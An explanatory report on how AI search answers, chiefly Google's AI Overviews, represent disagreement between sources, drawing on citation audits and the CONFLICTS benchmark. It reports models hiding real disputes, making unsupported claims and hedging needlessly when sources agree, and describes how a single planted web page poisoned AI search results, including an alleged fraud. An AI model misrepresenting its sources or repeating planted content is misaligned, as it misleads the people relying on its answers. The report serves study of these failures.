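# How AI-generated answers present source disagreement and uncertainty, and how users verify them

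## How an AI system turns several sources into one answer

For most of the web's history, a search engine returned a ranked list of links, and the reader chose which pages to open and whom to believe. Many search products now also return an AI answer, which a language model writes in reply to a question. Some AI answers draw only on what the model learned in training. Others use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents and the model then writes from them. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, which Google places above its search results. Google said that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

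### How common AI answers are

In the broadest measurement, *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that returned a Google AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries did not change, the increase came from changes at Google rather than in users' habits. Over the same period, AI Overviews spread from seven countries to 229.

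Other counts give very different numbers. Pew Research Center recorded people's browsing in March 2025 and found an AI summary on 18% of Google searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found an overview for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries sent to Google in March and April 2026. The web-analytics firm Similarweb put the share at 43% by July 2026, up from about 15% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing*. Google's separate AI Mode, which gives AI answers to a wider range of questions and takes follow-ups, accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

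Much of the spread comes from differences in the searches studied. Most of the MIT queries came from research collections of people's questions, whereas trending queries are often just a name or a team. When Xu and colleagues looked only at queries phrased as questions, the share with an overview rose from 13.7% to 64.7%, close to the MIT figure. So in the United States, typing a full question into Google will probably produce an AI answer, while typing one or two words probably will not.

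A reader who saw only the 67% figure, or only the 13.7% figure, would be poorly informed. An AI answer can leave its reader in the same position when there is a source conflict, meaning that the retrieved documents give answers that cannot all be true or all be accepted. Some conflicts, like the one between these percentages, mostly disappear once the reader knows what each source counted, but others are real disagreements.

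### An invented example

Suppose someone asks how many people attended a town's summer festival, and the system finds three pages. The local newspaper gives 40,000. A travel site also gives 40,000, because its writer copied the newspaper. The town council gives 25,000.

A list of links gives the reader three titles and a line or two from each page. If those lines include the figures, the reader can see that they differ. But the list doesn't show that the travel site copied the newspaper, so the reader may well count them as two independent sources against one.

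A single-figure answer would be "About 40,000 people attended", with links to the newspaper and the travel site. The reader gets a number quickly, with two links that seem to corroborate it, and has no reason to suspect that there is also a figure of 25,000. An answer that reports the conflict might read: "The local newspaper put attendance at 40,000, a figure repeated on a travel site. The town council's figure is 25,000." This takes a few more seconds to read, but the reader learns that the number is in doubt and whom to ask about it.

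The two pages with 40,000 count as one source because the travel site would have printed whatever the newspaper printed. If one of the two figures is right, neither is more likely beforehand, and anyone who does their own count gets it right four times in five, then each independent report multiplies the odds on its figure by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the travel site had done its own count, the odds on 40,000 would be 4 × 4 ÷ 4, which is 4 to 1, or 80%. Since it copied, its page multiplies the odds by 1, and they come to 4 ÷ 4, which is even, or 50%. Treating the copy as an independent report would therefore raise the apparent probability of 40,000 from 50% to 80%.

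The experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But a model can discount a copy only if it can tell that the page is a copy, and the paper concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about where each piece came from. That information is lost when a travel site repeats a newspaper's claim without writing "according to the newspaper."

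### Where a disagreement can drop out

An AI system answers a question from the web in roughly six steps: it forms search queries, retrieves pages, selects passages, writes the text, attaches citations and displays the result. Google and OpenAI publish only outlines of their systems, so outside researchers have to infer much of the rest. But these outlines show that disagreement between sources can be lost from the answer at any step.

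Few systems search for the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then review the results and run a narrower search. Google's systems send out several related queries at once, which the company calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google says a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to one search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. These extra searches can bring in rival views, but the phrasing of the question can still keep them out. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that asking why an iguana is a good pet and asking why it isn't may produce different answers. Similarly, asking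 how the festival managed to draw 40,000 people makes the council's page harder to find.

The system then retrieves the pages that rank highest for those queries. A page that ranks low, or whose owner blocks the search company's crawler, contributes nothing to the answer. Google acknowledges that when the vast majority of web material takes one view, the response may reflect that imbalance. Copying can easily produce such an imbalance, since ten more travel sites could repeat the newspaper's figure in an afternoon. The ordinary search results may not show the reader what the system retrieved. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query.

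The system takes passages from the retrieved pages. Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* mentions two common techniques for this: chunking, which cuts documents into pieces, and vector search, which picks the pieces closest in meaning to the query. If the newspaper gives 40,000 in its opening line and mentions the council's objection twelve paragraphs later, the system may pick only the opening line. The number of sources is also limited. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real queries to several systems. Ordinary Google search returned nine or ten links per query, AI Overviews cited seven sources on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three. When an answer cites only three sources, the newspaper and its copy may be two of them.

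When a model combines several passages into one text, it also draws on its prior knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested two small models on 500 trivia questions, using documents that contained an altered statement. The models followed the altered statement more often when told to put the documents first than when the instructions also allowed prior knowledge. The model's memory is thus another source, but it has no link for the reader to open. It can also affect which of the other sources the model follows. In experiments reported in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopted an outside error more readily when it matched an answer they already treated as plausible.

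AI summaries are also short, with a median of 67 words in the Pew Research Center data, so a sentence about a disagreement takes up a fair part of one. Such a sentence is hard to get right, because neither the newspaper's page nor the council's contains it and the model usually has to compose it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) draws on 131,087 sentences that models wrote from supplied passages and people labeled for errors. Sentences copied from the passages contained errors 1.9% of the time, and sentences the models composed 12.2% of the time. If these rates hold for sentences about conflicts, copying is safer, but a model that copies will tend to give only one side.

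Citations often do not record what the model read before it wrote. Maarten de Rijke, a professor of information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, told Communications of the ACM that in many cases models write first and "then retroactively seek evidence". Google's *AI features and your website* describes a practice that may be milder, in which its models identify further supporting pages while they generate the response. A search for pages that support the sentence "About 40,000 people attended" will find the newspaper and the travel site. The council's page supports no sentence in the answer, so it gets no link.

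Sources can also be lost at the last step, when the answer is displayed. On a desktop computer, an AI Overview highlights up to three sources beside the text and puts the rest behind a button, while a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more", as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) illustrates. A dissenting page can therefore pass every earlier step and still be hidden, and few readers open even the links they can see. In May 2026 Google announced that it would put more links next to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This should make individual sentences easier to check, but it won't help readers find a page that no sentence mentions.

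### Correct, supported and fair

An answer consists of claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. A claim is correct if it is true, and supported, or grounded, if the cited source states or implies it. The answer as a whole can represent the disagreement among its sources fairly or unfairly. One of these properties can be present without the others, as the festival example shows, so asking only whether an answer is right is not enough. Suppose that a ticket count, published after the answers below, shows that the correct figure is 25,000.

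| Answer | Correct? | Supported by its links? | Fair to the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40,000 attended", linked to the newspaper | No | Yes | No |
| "25,000 attended", linked to the newspaper | Yes | No | No |
| "25,000 attended", linked to the council | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Two separate counts gave 40,000 and one gave 25,000", linked to all three pages | No | No: the figures are there, the second count is not | No |
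| "The newspaper's figure is 40,000 and the council's 25,000", with the links swapped | Yes, about the reports | No | Yes |

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources behind AI Overviews was largely independent of how faithfully the claims reflected those sources, so using better sources does not by itself fix unsupported claims.

A fair answer gives each source space according to the state of the evidence. Once the ticket count is out, an answer that still presents 40,000 and 25,000 as equally well supported creates false balance, which means presenting a settled question as though it were open. Google warns of a related fault in AI Mode, whose comparisons may occasionally seem to equate things that are not equivalent. The opposite fault, omitting real disagreement, may be more common. Aral and colleagues found that the content of AI results was less varied than that of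 traditional results in every category of query, and they want platforms to highlight disagreement between reputable sources. This is only indirect evidence of lost disagreement, since ten links can also vary in ways that do not matter to the question.

### The model's uncertainty and the evidence's

An answer can be uncertain because the model lacks information or because the available evidence is inconclusive. A model that has not searched may lack the festival's attendance figure, even if one official count exists and nobody disputes it. Retrieval can fix this. But a model that has read all three festival pages correctly still cannot determine how many people came, because the pages do not settle it. A ticket count would help here, but a better model would not.

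A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. Under the assumptions made earlier, a calibrated system would give the figure of 40,000 a confidence of 50%. A system that counted the travel site as an independent source would give it 80%, and over many such cases it would be wrong far more often than the implied 20% of the time.

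Hedging is wording that marks doubt, such as "may", "some studies suggest" or "it is disputed". It is easy to add and often vague. Readers would take the "about" in "about 40,000" for rounding and would not guess that another source's figure is 15,000 lower. "It is disputed" is better because it at least attributes the doubt to the evidence. Abstention is declining to answer, either because the system lacks the information or because the evidence does not settle the question. For the festival, a bare refusal would withhold two figures that the reader could use, so reporting both seems better. Abstention is the honest choice when the system has found nothing relevant.

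Users can verify a claim by checking it against its cited source or an independent one. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and see whether it supports the answer, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises checking important information in more than one place. The two checks catch different faults. A reader who opens the newspaper's page will find 40,000 there, which shows that the claim is supported but not that it is true. A reader who then looks for a second source and finds the travel site will feel surer without having better grounds. Only the council's page would reveal the conflict, and the single-figure answer does not link to it.

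## Google's AI Overviews and whether their links support them

Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, opened as a museum on May 11, 1986, and the Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. When a tester asked Google for the year, the AI Overview gave 1987 and linked to three pages. The first was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with nothing about the opening date. The second was a travel blog that was inexact about the date. The third was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, but the AI Overview did not mention this conflict.

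The example comes from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. The article also includes the case of Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto. In late 2025, he saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The Overview's answer was that there were "no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased", and it appeared directly above a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death."

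Punwasi could tell something was wrong because the ordinary search results were still on the page. Someone asking about the museum would have had to open the third link and notice that it gave two years.

### The audit for The New York Times

The AI startup Oumi found the Marley answer in an audit it did at the newspaper's request. The audit's questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the set, describes it as designed to be hard and reports that GPT-4o and Claude, leading models at the time, each got less than half of it right. According to *HalluLens* (2025), every question must also have a single answer that does not change over time.

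Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two runs, Google upgraded the model behind its most complex Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. For each question, a program opened a browser, ran the search, expanded the Overview and took a screenshot. Another model then converted the screenshot to text. If no Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.

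The program then downloaded the cited pages. Most links in an Overview lead to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the questions for which every link did so and the program could find the passage. GPT-5 judged whether the Overview contained SimpleQA's answer. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. People checked a small sample of these judgments by hand. On 25 accurate Overviews, they found no false positives from HallOumi++ and about 3% false negatives.

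Accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two gives the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

- October 2025: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 0.54
- February 2026: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40

The product for February is close to the 39% that Oumi reports. So Google's answers were right more often after the upgrade, but the share of answers that a reader could fully confirm from the links fell by about a quarter.

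An Overview is "correct" if it gets the requested fact right, but it is "fully supported" only if its links back up every claim it makes. An Overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening and links to a source for it is not fully supported if it adds an unsupported remark about the building. The published figures do not separate these cases from ones where the year itself has no support, so the 56% does not show that the links usually failed to back up the answer itself.

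The cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, and around 40% of Overviews had every claim supported. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of support, only about 14% of Overviews with five claims (0.67⁵) would be fully supported. So unless most Overviews were very short, the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some Overviews rather than spread evenly across them.

Google's AI Overviews also sometimes found the right page but then wrote a wrong answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's site, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but replied that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism site but named the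 Neuse River instead of the Little River.

### How well the audit holds up

The audit's most quoted number, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is probably its least reliable. The Miami Herald article bases it on more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of those is 51 million. That total is right only if every search produces an Overview. If 43% do, which was Similarweb's figure for July 2026, the total falls to about 22 million. At the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured for trending queries, it falls to about 7 million. All three totals also depend on Google making errors as often on everyday searches as on questions chosen for their difficulty.

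Google objected to the questions too. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contained incorrect information and that the questions did not reflect what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, which its own researchers made by cleaning up SimpleQA and keeping 1,000 of its questions.

The complaint about errors in the test has some merit. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong reference answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. At one stage of the cleaning, the researchers removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers. That is more than the 9% of Overviews that Oumi marked wrong, so some of Google's "errors" may be faults in the test. But the 12% probably overstates the problem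 in the full set. By then the researchers had repeatedly favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions are likely to be common among those.

Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the original and cleaned sets are within about 3 percentage points of each other, and left readers to decide whether it should have tested Google's product on Google's data. The similar scores don't show that the faults in the original set were harmless, because they are partly a result of how Google built the cleaned set. As Haas and colleagues removed or corrected doubtful items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then discarded questions that all the leading models could answer, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6%.

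Neither set shows much about how Overviews handle disagreement. SimpleQA includes only questions with one answer, and the cleaned version drops those whose sources could not be reconciled. Cleaning might well remove a question like the Marley one, for which a single Wikipedia page gives two years. Overviews could score 91% on such a test whether they handle questions with divided evidence well or badly.

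The Decoder points out that the audit also does not show whether people would have found more correct information from ordinary search results. Google's own analysis offers a rough comparison with a model working alone. It found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said that Overviews did better because they draw on search.

The main doubts about the support figures concern the judge and the text it had to read. Oumi could not see what Google gives Gemini, so it assumed that the model had the linked passages plus each page's title and address. Gemini may also have read other parts of those pages, or sources that Google never showed. The judge would then count a claim as unsupported even if its support appeared elsewhere on the linked page. This makes the links look worse than they are for someone who reads the whole page, but it matters less for a reader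 who looks only at the linked passage, where the support is missing either way.

The judge may also be too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited Overviews on medical questions using the public version of HallOumi, and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The coders found support for 67 of them and HallOumi for 54. HallOumi++ is newer and reportedly more accurate, but Oumi checked only 25 Overviews by hand, too few to rule out the same strictness.

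If the judge was equally strict in both months, its strictness would inflate both the 37% and the 56% but wouldn't explain the rise between them. Other explanations are possible, such as Gemini 3 rewording its sources more freely. Google can also give different answers to the same query seconds apart, though this variation should mostly average out over many questions. The rise in unsupported material therefore seems better established than the exact percentages.

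It is also unclear how many Overviews the figures are based on. The Miami Herald article mentions 5,380 cited sources, little more than one per search, while the median Overview in Xu and colleagues' data had eight. Oumi required every link to lead to a findable passage, which may have excluded a large share of the 4,326 questions, and neither the newspaper nor the company says how many remained.

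Finally, Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building custom AI models and advertises free credits for it in its write-up of the audit. The newspaper suggested the study, which makes it less likely that Oumi picked a flattering test. However, HallOumi++ was not public when the write-up appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement. The write-up is also careless in places. The judge of correctness is GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another, and the headline gives the share of untrustworthy Overviews as 50% when the text implies 61%.

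### Earlier and later measurements

The standard way to measure whether links support an answer comes from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They defined two quantities:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

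Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has three links, two of which fully support it, and the other two sentences have no links. Recall is 1/3 because only one of the three sentences is fully supported, and precision is 2/3 because two of the three links support their sentence. A system that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Two links that each support half a sentence can both count toward precision if together they support the whole sentence and no other link does so alone. Oumi's 67% is close to a recall figure, and the audit has no equivalent of precision.

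In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, with large differences between products. YouChat's recall was 11.1% and Perplexity's was 68.7%.

Annotators tended to rate products as more helpful when their citations were less precise. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on only four products, whose average helpfulness ratings ranged from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The proposed explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat, whose citations were the most precise, often copied closely from its sources, so its links supported its sentences even when those sentences didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

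Citation recall and precision fit the Marley case badly, because the Wikipedia page both supports and contradicts 1987. Xu and colleagues have a label for such cases. In their audit of Overviews on trending searches, a model compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages and sorted them as follows:

| Relation of the claim to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% |
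| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% |
| Contradicted | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

An example of the last kind is the Overview that called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. It cited a Hollywood Reporter page that dated the film to 2023 and a Netflix page that dated it to 2024. The 1.4% comes to 1,367 claims, or roughly one for every five or six Overviews. This count excludes any conflict with pages that Google did not cite.

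Two human annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The 11% rate of unsupported claims may still be an overestimate. Xu and colleagues did not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim in doubt, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The model also wrongly marked some claims about weather forecasts and school closings as unsupported, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

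The four audits give very different rates of support:

| Audit | Questions | Judge | Claims or sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, early 2023 | Mixed queries, four other products | People | 51.5% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | SimpleQA | HallOumi++, linked passages only | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, full pages | 89.0% |
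| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions, often long | Public HallOumi, corrected for its errors | 56.7% |

These rates do not show a trend over time, because the questions and judges also changed. Half of the trending searches were about sports, where recent news pages are likely to state the fact plainly, whereas SimpleQA asks about obscure facts. Topic alone does not explain the gaps. For the small group of health searches in their sample, Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims were consistent with the sources, far above the rate Agnoli and colleagues found for longer and harder health questions.

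The results of the two audits from early 2026 are much closer when measured per Overview. Xu and colleagues found that the links supported every claim in 41.9% of Overviews, and Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported. The similarity is partly coincidental, since only Oumi required the answer to be correct. But in both samples, most Overviews contained at least one claim that their links didn't support.

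### How to manufacture agreement

An answer that its links fully support can still be wrong if the linked pages are wrong, and anyone can publish a page. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, argued that people could get Google to treat them as world experts by publishing a blog post that says they are. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tried this by publishing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. The post ranked him first at a South Dakota championship that never took place.

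A day later, Germain searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. According to the Miami Herald article, Google put him first among half a dozen who had "gained notoriety for their prowess" and cited his victory in South Dakota. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, the trick also worked on ChatGPT and took about 20 minutes.

This answer could have received a perfect score in a citation audit, because the linked page did state the claim. There was also no conflict to report, since nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. The answer needed a warning that everything in it came from one man's website. Instead, wording such as "gained notoriety" suggests that many people had noticed.

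Google's spokesperson replied that the company's protections keep the overwhelming majority of spam out of its results and that most such examples involve searches people would not make. That fairly describes the hot dog example, but looking up a new acquaintance's name is an ordinary search with few competing pages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used manipulated Overviews to pass as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

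A manipulator needs many more pages when a subject already has many, and language models make them easy to write. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini chatbot, which is separate from AI Overviews, cite AI-written pages. They submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment and collected 26,266 cited pages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages with extractable text as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

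The true share of AI-written pages may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, though it made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts prepared for testing. An AI-written page can still be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the pages were accurate or whether they repeated one another.

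Repetition is the greater worry for source conflicts. A model asked to write an article about Marley's museum might take 1987 from an existing page and leave out the 1986 beside it. The article would then be a second apparent source for the wrong year, like the travel site in the festival example. Readers would have little help spotting this. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

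## The CONFLICTS benchmark and the kinds of disagreement between sources

How an answer should treat a conflict between sources depends on why they differ. The Wikipedia page behind the wrong answer about Bob Marley's museum gave two opening years, 1986 and 1987. Because 1987 was a mistake, a good answer would have given only 1986. If two historians had instead disagreed about what counts as the opening, giving only one year would have hidden a real dispute.

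*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) defines five categories of disagreement between sources and describes how a model should answer in each case. The researchers, from Google Research and Bar-Ilan University, released the CONFLICTS benchmark in June 2025 to measure whether models answer that way.

### The five categories

| Category | Example question | What the sources give | What the answer should do |
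|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; US commuters get to work faster by car | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; another page advises diabetics against it | Report the debate and summarize each side neutrally |
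| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure, with older ones mentioned at most as older |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | April 4, 2017, and May 30, 2017 | Ignore the wrong source |

In this scheme, sources agree when they refer to the same fact, even if one is more exact than another. A page on the topic that does not answer the question also creates no conflict. For example, one of the Titanic results gives April 11, which is when the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland, a day after it left Southampton.

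Complementary information differs from conflicting opinions in that one person could reasonably accept every answer. For example, a person can accept that buses are better than cars in some cities and worse in others, or that "CI" can mean either confidential informant or circle inspector in police work. The claims that humans are fundamentally good and that they are fundamentally evil are conflicting opinions because no one can accept both. Conflicting opinions also include contradictory research, such as on whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, and unsettled history, such as whether the sausage in a hot dog came from Frankfurt or Vienna.

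Outdated information and misinformation both arise on factual questions with one right answer. Information is outdated if the answer has changed since the page was written. A page contains misinformation if it is simply wrong, whether or not the error is deliberate. In the Prison Break example, the faulty page probably confused the finale with the premiere, since another result gives May 30 as the date the season ended.

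The attendance at the invented town festival is harder to categorize. Only one figure can be right, which suggests the misinformation category. But until a ticket count appears, nobody knows which page to ignore, so the answer should report both figures, as it would for a debate. New evidence can therefore change the right category even if the original pages stay the same.

No single rule works for all five categories. Always showing both sides suits the question about diabetes, but it would cast doubt on the Titanic date, which nobody disputes, and give a mistake about Prison Break the same standing as the truth. Always giving one answer fails on the diabetes question. It also fails on the question of which airport is the biggest, because King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia has the most land and Atlanta's airport has the most passengers. Trusting the newest page gets the marriage count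 right but doesn't help with the question about human nature. In the benchmark, the right response is to present a debate for 25% of the questions, give one answer for 50%, and combine several compatible answers for the other 25%.

### How the researchers built it

Cattan and colleagues took their questions from existing collections that tend to produce conflicts. The largest group, 162 questions, came from ConflictingQA, which pairs yes-or-no questions with web pages on both sides. Another 146 came from SituatedQA, whose questions have answers that depend on the place or date, and 95 came from FreshQA, which covers fast-changing facts. The remaining 55 are unambiguous questions from QACC.

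ConflictingQA already had pages that its makers had found through Google. For the other questions, the researchers retrieved Google's top ten results. They downloaded the full pages because the short previews on the results page were misleading. For "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these referred to different events in the company's history. The researchers kept the most relevant passage from each page, roughly 400 words long.

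Two annotators with linguistic expertise labeled each question independently and then discussed disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. To save reading time, the annotators saw the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave based on each page alone, which they were told to treat as an optional hint. They could choose "other" if no category fitted, but never did. After the researchers dropped 18 questions without relevant results, 458 remained, with an average of 9.2 search results each. The annotators found no conflict in 161, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5.

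The benchmark scores answers in three ways:

- **Expected behavior** is the share of answers that treat the disagreement as its category requires. A model makes this judgment, with separate instructions and examples for each category.
- **Answer recall** is the share of answers that contain the correct answer. It applies only to the 228 questions that have a single one.
- **Factual grounding** is the share of factual sentences that the retrieved pages support.

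### Results for models of 2025

The researchers first asked five models to name the category of each conflict. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 59.2%, and the weakest, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 53.1%. A program that always guessed "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

They then had models write answers under four conditions. The plain prompt asked for a concise, high-quality answer with citations and did not mention conflicts. In a two-step version, the model predicted the category and then wrote an answer with that prediction in view. A one-step version put all five definitions in a single prompt. Finally, the researchers told the model the category that the annotators had chosen. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, which reasons before it answers, behaved as expected:

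| Condition | Conflicting opinions | No conflict | Complementary information | Outdated information and misinformation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36.2% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Predicts category first | 73.3% | 74.7% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| All definitions in one prompt | 69.8% | 71.0% | 78.1% | 78.8% | 73.6% |
| Told the category | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 89.3% |

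With the plain prompt, the model did by far the worst on questions where sources really disagreed. The researchers read 40 of its failed answers and found that, on questions with conflicting opinions, it either gave only one viewpoint or gave several while leaning strongly toward one.

The same model presented the debate properly in 87.9% of cases once it was told there was one, so this was not mainly a lack of ability. Predicting the category first closed about 70% of the gap, even though many of the predictions were presumably wrong. Nearly all of the overall gain from that step came from questions with conflicting opinions.

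Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model clues about how its answers would be judged. The prompts that named a category also described it, and the judge worked from a description of the same category.

### Why good grounding can hide a dispute

All the models scored above 90% on factual grounding with the plain prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 96.2%. A one-sided answer can still score highly because the measure covers only the sentences the model wrote.

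Suppose an answer about fasting and diabetes has two sentences. One says that small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, and the other says that fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Retrieved pages support both, so grounding is 2/2, or 100%. The page that advises diabetics against fasting does not affect the score, because no sentence mentions it. Adding a supported sentence about that advice would make the score 3/3, still 100%. If the judge found the added sentence unsupported, the score would fall to 2/3, or 67%. A developer who optimized for grounding alone would therefore gain nothing from the extra sentence and would risk a lower score.

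Answer recall cannot detect the problem either, because it excludes questions with conflicting opinions. Both measures can also miss cases where a model handles a source's error badly. One model's answer gave April 4 as the premiere of the Prison Break season and added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", citing the mistaken page. The answer contains the right date and its citations match the sources, but it presents the wrong date as if it were also correct.

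Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They measured how evenly answers draw on their sources by removing sources in different combinations and recording how much less likely the answer's wording became, according to a small separate model. On questions with opposing perspectives, the sources supported 92.5% of the claims by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Yet its score for unevenness was 34.5, on a scale from 0 (all sources contribute equally) to 100 (one contributes everything). Uneven use does not prove that an answer omitted a side, since a short sentence may be enough to represent it. Models also favored whatever evidence came first, which is more worrying because the order of the search results could then affect which side of a dispute gets more space.

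Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's live search assistant, Yuanbao. All had passed the service's own correctness check, but 32 (12.5%) ignored a conflict among the retrieved pages. The real share may be higher, because the audit stopped at each answer's first failed check, and 112 answers failed before the check for conflicts. Of the 144 answers checked for conflicts, 22% ignored one. Of the 112 earlier failures, 85 involved several cited pages that did not provide independent support, like the newspaper and the travel site in the festival example.

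A measure of hidden disputes has to take account of what the answer leaves out, which is the aim of *ConflictScore* (2026).

### Needless hedging

Models also sometimes hedged needlessly when the sources agreed. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking failed to behave as expected 21.6% of the time with the plain prompt. Needless hedging, including listing several possible answers, was a frequent fault in the failed answers that Cattan and colleagues read. Not every failure was of this kind, so 21.6% is an upper limit for needless hedging.

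Hedging was also common when some pages were merely old. When the question was how many people had been on the International Space Station, one model's answer was that 258 had visited as of May 2022 and that other sources put the number at over 260. The number had gone up over time, and one of the pages gave 279 as of March 2024, but the answer made the difference look like a disagreement between experts. A better answer led with 279 and identified the lower numbers as older.

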